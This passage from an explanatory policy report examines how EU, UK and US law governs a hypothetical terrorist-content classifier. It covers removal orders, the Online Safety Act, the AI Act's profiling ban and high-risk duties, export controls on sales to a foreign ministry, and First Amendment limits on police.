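Platforms that received a removal order took down the content in 92% of cases. That figure dates from April 2025, so it excludes the roughly 1,400 orders issued since December 2025, and it doesn't measure how often platforms met the one-hour deadline. The Commission concluded that the rules were effective against online terrorism and extremism, according to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026). A high removal rate is weak evidence of that, because supporters can upload the same video elsewhere. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a Dutch study, found it hard to measure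 how the rules affect the amount of terrorist content that remains available.

The evaluation of the EU's law on terrorist content online was due in June 2024. According to ICCT's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784 addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online*, the Commission ordered a supporting study that covered only the period up to the end of 2024. The digital rights group EDRi (2024) had already noted that the Commission's first report on the law came more than eight months late.

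Countries use the Regulation differently. Germany issued 482 orders in 2024 and 245 in 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall to platforms removing more material after a referral, which made an order unnecessary. Of the 245 orders, 203 went to companies outside Germany, and companies failed to carry out only about two (0.8%), according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*. Irish police issued only one order in 2025, their first, as Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* reports. But Ireland's media regulator found four times in 2024 and 2025 that social media platforms were exposed to terrorist content. The invented platform in Dublin would therefore deal mostly with foreign police about individual videos and with the Irish regulator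 about its classifier.

Authorities send about 56 referrals for every order, but the Regulation's safeguards mainly protect people affected by orders. The Regulation doesn't require authorities to give reasons for a referral, and no second authority reviews it. If the platform then removes the video only for breaking the platform's own terms, it generally doesn't have to keep a copy for six months.

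A change to the official terrorist list can also suddenly change what authorities pursue. The EU listed Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a terrorist organisation on 19 February 2026. Europol's referral unit later led an action against 14,200 posts linked to the Guard, according to Albanian Daily News' *EU Targets Iran’s Revolutionary Guard Propaganda Ecosystem in an Online Crackdown*. A classifier trained in 2025 would probably classify many such posts as ordinary state propaganda.

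### British users

A platform with many users in Britain must also comply with the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of terrorist content on their services, take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

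Under the Act, terrorist content is content that amounts to a listed terrorism offence, such as encouraging terrorism or inviting support for a banned organisation. A platform must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the required state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. A classifier's score estimates how closely a post resembles the classifier's training examples, so it doesn't directly show whether either condition is met.

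Ofcom's first code of practice for such platforms, from December 2024, recommends hash matching for child sexual abuse images but not for terrorist content, for which it relies on general moderation and removing accounts run by banned organisations. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed adding hash matching for terrorist content, which would not require the French classifier. It planned final decisions for 2026, so companies need to check which version of the code is in force. The codes aren't compulsory, but a company that follows them counts as complying with the duties they cover.

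Ofcom can go further and, after obtaining an expert's report, order a platform to use accredited technology to find terrorist content in public posts. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy that the government approves. The EU Regulation rules out requiring platforms to use automated detection.

### When the police buy the classifier

The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Content moderation isn't on the high-risk list, so the French company has few duties under the Act when it sells to the platform. The list does include several uses by police and border agencies.

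The rules for police depend on whether they evaluate posts or the people who wrote them. If officers run the classifier over public posts and refer the worst ones to platforms, without evaluating the authors, the use is probably not high-risk. If they add up the scores of each account's posts and rank the account owners, they are profiling, which in EU law means using automated processing to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The Act treats profiling in the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes as high-risk.

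Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that assesses, solely from profiling or personality traits, the risk that a person will commit a crime. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The ban doesn't cover software that helps people assess somebody's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if police have evidence that a man bought bomb-making chemicals, they may use the classifier to sort through his 40,000 posts, but they may not run it on everyone in his city and use the profiles alone to predict who will attack.

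Because of the word "solely", a police force could add travel records to the posts and claim that the prediction no longer rests on profiling alone, although travel records may be just another part of a profile. It could also argue that the score measures present support for a group rather than future crime. Even if a court accepted either argument, the system would still be high-risk.

The Act also lists as high-risk any AI system that assesses the security risk posed by someone who wants to enter the EU or has already entered, and any that helps officials decide applications for visas, asylum or residence permits. An EU country could therefore screen students' posts with AI, as the United States does, but it would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

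Those duties address several faults in the field's datasets. The developer must examine the training data for bias and make them representative and as free of errors as possible. It must also document how the system works, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system. An assessor who asked for error rates on posts by devout Muslims would find that the only negative class had been random tweets.

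The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police and border uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, so a police force that buys the classifier early may have years before it must meet the requirements.

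The delay doesn't affect the ban on predicting crime from profiling alone, or the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing. Under the directive, police may process data about religion or political opinions only when strictly necessary. They also can't make a decision that seriously harms someone based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises it and gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene. A score of 0.83 is therefore not enough for an arrest, but the directive doesn't require the developer to test the score across languages or religions.

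The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence service could buy the same classifier as the police and rank the same people without having to follow the Act's high-risk duties or its ban on prediction. Both the police and the intelligence services handle terrorism, so a government's choice of agency can decide whether the Act applies. If the intelligence service passes the system to the police for criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use. The European Convention on Human Rights covers both agencies and requires surveillance to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. But people seldom learn that an intelligence service has scored them, which makes the Convention hard to rely on.

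### Selling to a foreign ministry

Suppose an interior ministry outside the EU now wants the classifier to find "extremists" among its critics. The AI Act covers systems that companies sell or authorities use in the EU, and systems whose output is used there. It doesn't prohibit exports, so the French company may be free to sell the ministry a system that French police could not lawfully use.

The remaining barrier is the EU's export control regulation, 2021/821, which covers dual-use items, meaning products with both civilian and military or similarly sensitive uses. Its list of items that always need a licence includes phone interception equipment, tools for delivering spyware and some software that police use to search intercepted communications. A program that only classifies text isn't on the list.

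An unlisted product can still need a licence if it is a "cyber-surveillance item", meaning one specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The exporter needs a licence if the national authority has told it that the buyer may use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks show that the buyer intends such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

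The classifier on its own probably doesn't meet the first condition, because the company designed it to help platforms moderate posts that their users submit. But if the company adds a crawler that collects the posts of named dissidents, links their accounts and ranks them without their knowledge, the package analyses data from telecommunication systems and is well suited to covert surveillance. The Commission's 2024 guidelines for exporters don't require covert surveillance to be a product's only possible use, so calling the package a moderation tool wouldn't necessarily exempt it. Some doubt remains because the posts are public, but the people posting may not know that a ministry is compiling a file on them.

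The ministry could exploit the difference between the two products by buying the bare classifier, obtaining a crawler elsewhere and combining them after delivery. It might not need the French company at all, since it could use a general language model, which was not specially designed for surveillance. Export controls are therefore more likely to stop the sale of a complete monitoring system, with installation and technical support, than to keep a buyer from classifying text.

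The second condition also has a weakness. The duty to notify depends on what the exporter's checks reveal, so a company that asks few questions is less likely to trigger it. A careful seller would ask which laws the ministry enforces, whose posts it will collect and what happens to people whose posts are flagged. The company could also keep the model on its own server and cut off access if it found out that the ministry had broken its promises.

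### An American buyer

US law leaves an American platform that buys a detector almost free to decide what to remove, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold platforms liable for an Islamic State attack merely because they had hosted and recommended the group's content.

American police have much less freedom to act on what the classifier flags. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can't punish someone for advocating violence unless the speech is intended to incite imminent lawless action and likely to do so. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to treat even advice on peaceful activities as material support when it is given to a foreign terrorist group, but distinguished this from independent advocacy. A post that says only "The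 caliphate remains" is therefore protected, whereas recruiting for Islamic State can be a crime. A classifier trained on the EU's definition, which includes some glorification of attacks, would flag a good deal of speech that American police can't punish.

The Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech more clearly than its power to monitor it. Police can generally read public posts without a warrant. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

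The rights of other non-citizens are contested. In 1945 the Supreme Court wrote that foreigners living in the country have freedom of speech, but in 1952 it allowed the deportation of former Communist Party members. In 1972 it let the government refuse a visa to the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, even though American professors wanted to hear him speak. A foreigner applying from abroad therefore has very little protection if the classifier flags a political post. Students and workers already in the country may have more, because lower courts have recently ruled against deportation for protected speech, but the government's appeal in the professors' case is still pending.

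### Too much removed, or too little?

Critics of the European rules complain both that platforms remove too much and that they leave dangerous material online. *Regulating online terrorist content*, a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on the experience of more than 60 experts from police forces, regulators, companies, universities and civil society. The agency wants the EU to avoid giving platforms incentives to remove too much, and warns that Muslims and Arabic speakers are disproportionately affected.

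A platform that persistently misses the one-hour deadline risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Countries can also penalise platforms for weak safeguards or for ignoring complaints, but the Regulation sets no comparable figure for those failures. A cautious company may therefore lower its classifier's threshold to leave fewer posts for an authority to find, even if this removes more news reports and war footage.

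Some evidence counts against this objection. The consultancy Ecorys, which carried out the Dutch study, found no signs that the law had led to excessive removal of lawful content. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the European Commission said it knew of no challenges to removal orders. But an uploader may not know about an order or may be unable to afford a court case in another country, and if a classifier removes a video before any authority sees it, there is no order to challenge. Removal orders, for which an official must give reasons, probably cause fewer mistakes than the platforms' own software.

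The objection that the Regulation catches too little is also well founded. It doesn't cover private messages, and the Commission says that extremist networks are moving from open platforms to closed chats and encrypted services. Platforms have no general duty to search for terrorist content, so a small file-sharing site can host a bomb-making manual until somebody reports it. FRA adds that far-right content receives less scrutiny. A platform can therefore remove too many Arabic news clips while leaving up too many neo-Nazi manuals. Lowering the classifier's threshold would remove even more of the news clips and might still miss the manuals.

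The European Commission said in February that it would explore strengthening the Regulation once the evaluation was complete. Europol also plans a European hash database that authorities and platforms can use to flag and match files. It could help small sites that can't afford a classifier. However, the database is meant to include "violent extremist" as well as terrorist content, and the Commission acknowledges that EU law doesn't define violent extremism. Without a definition, a platform that doubts an entry has no legal standard to check it against, and an uploader would struggle to prove the entry wrong.
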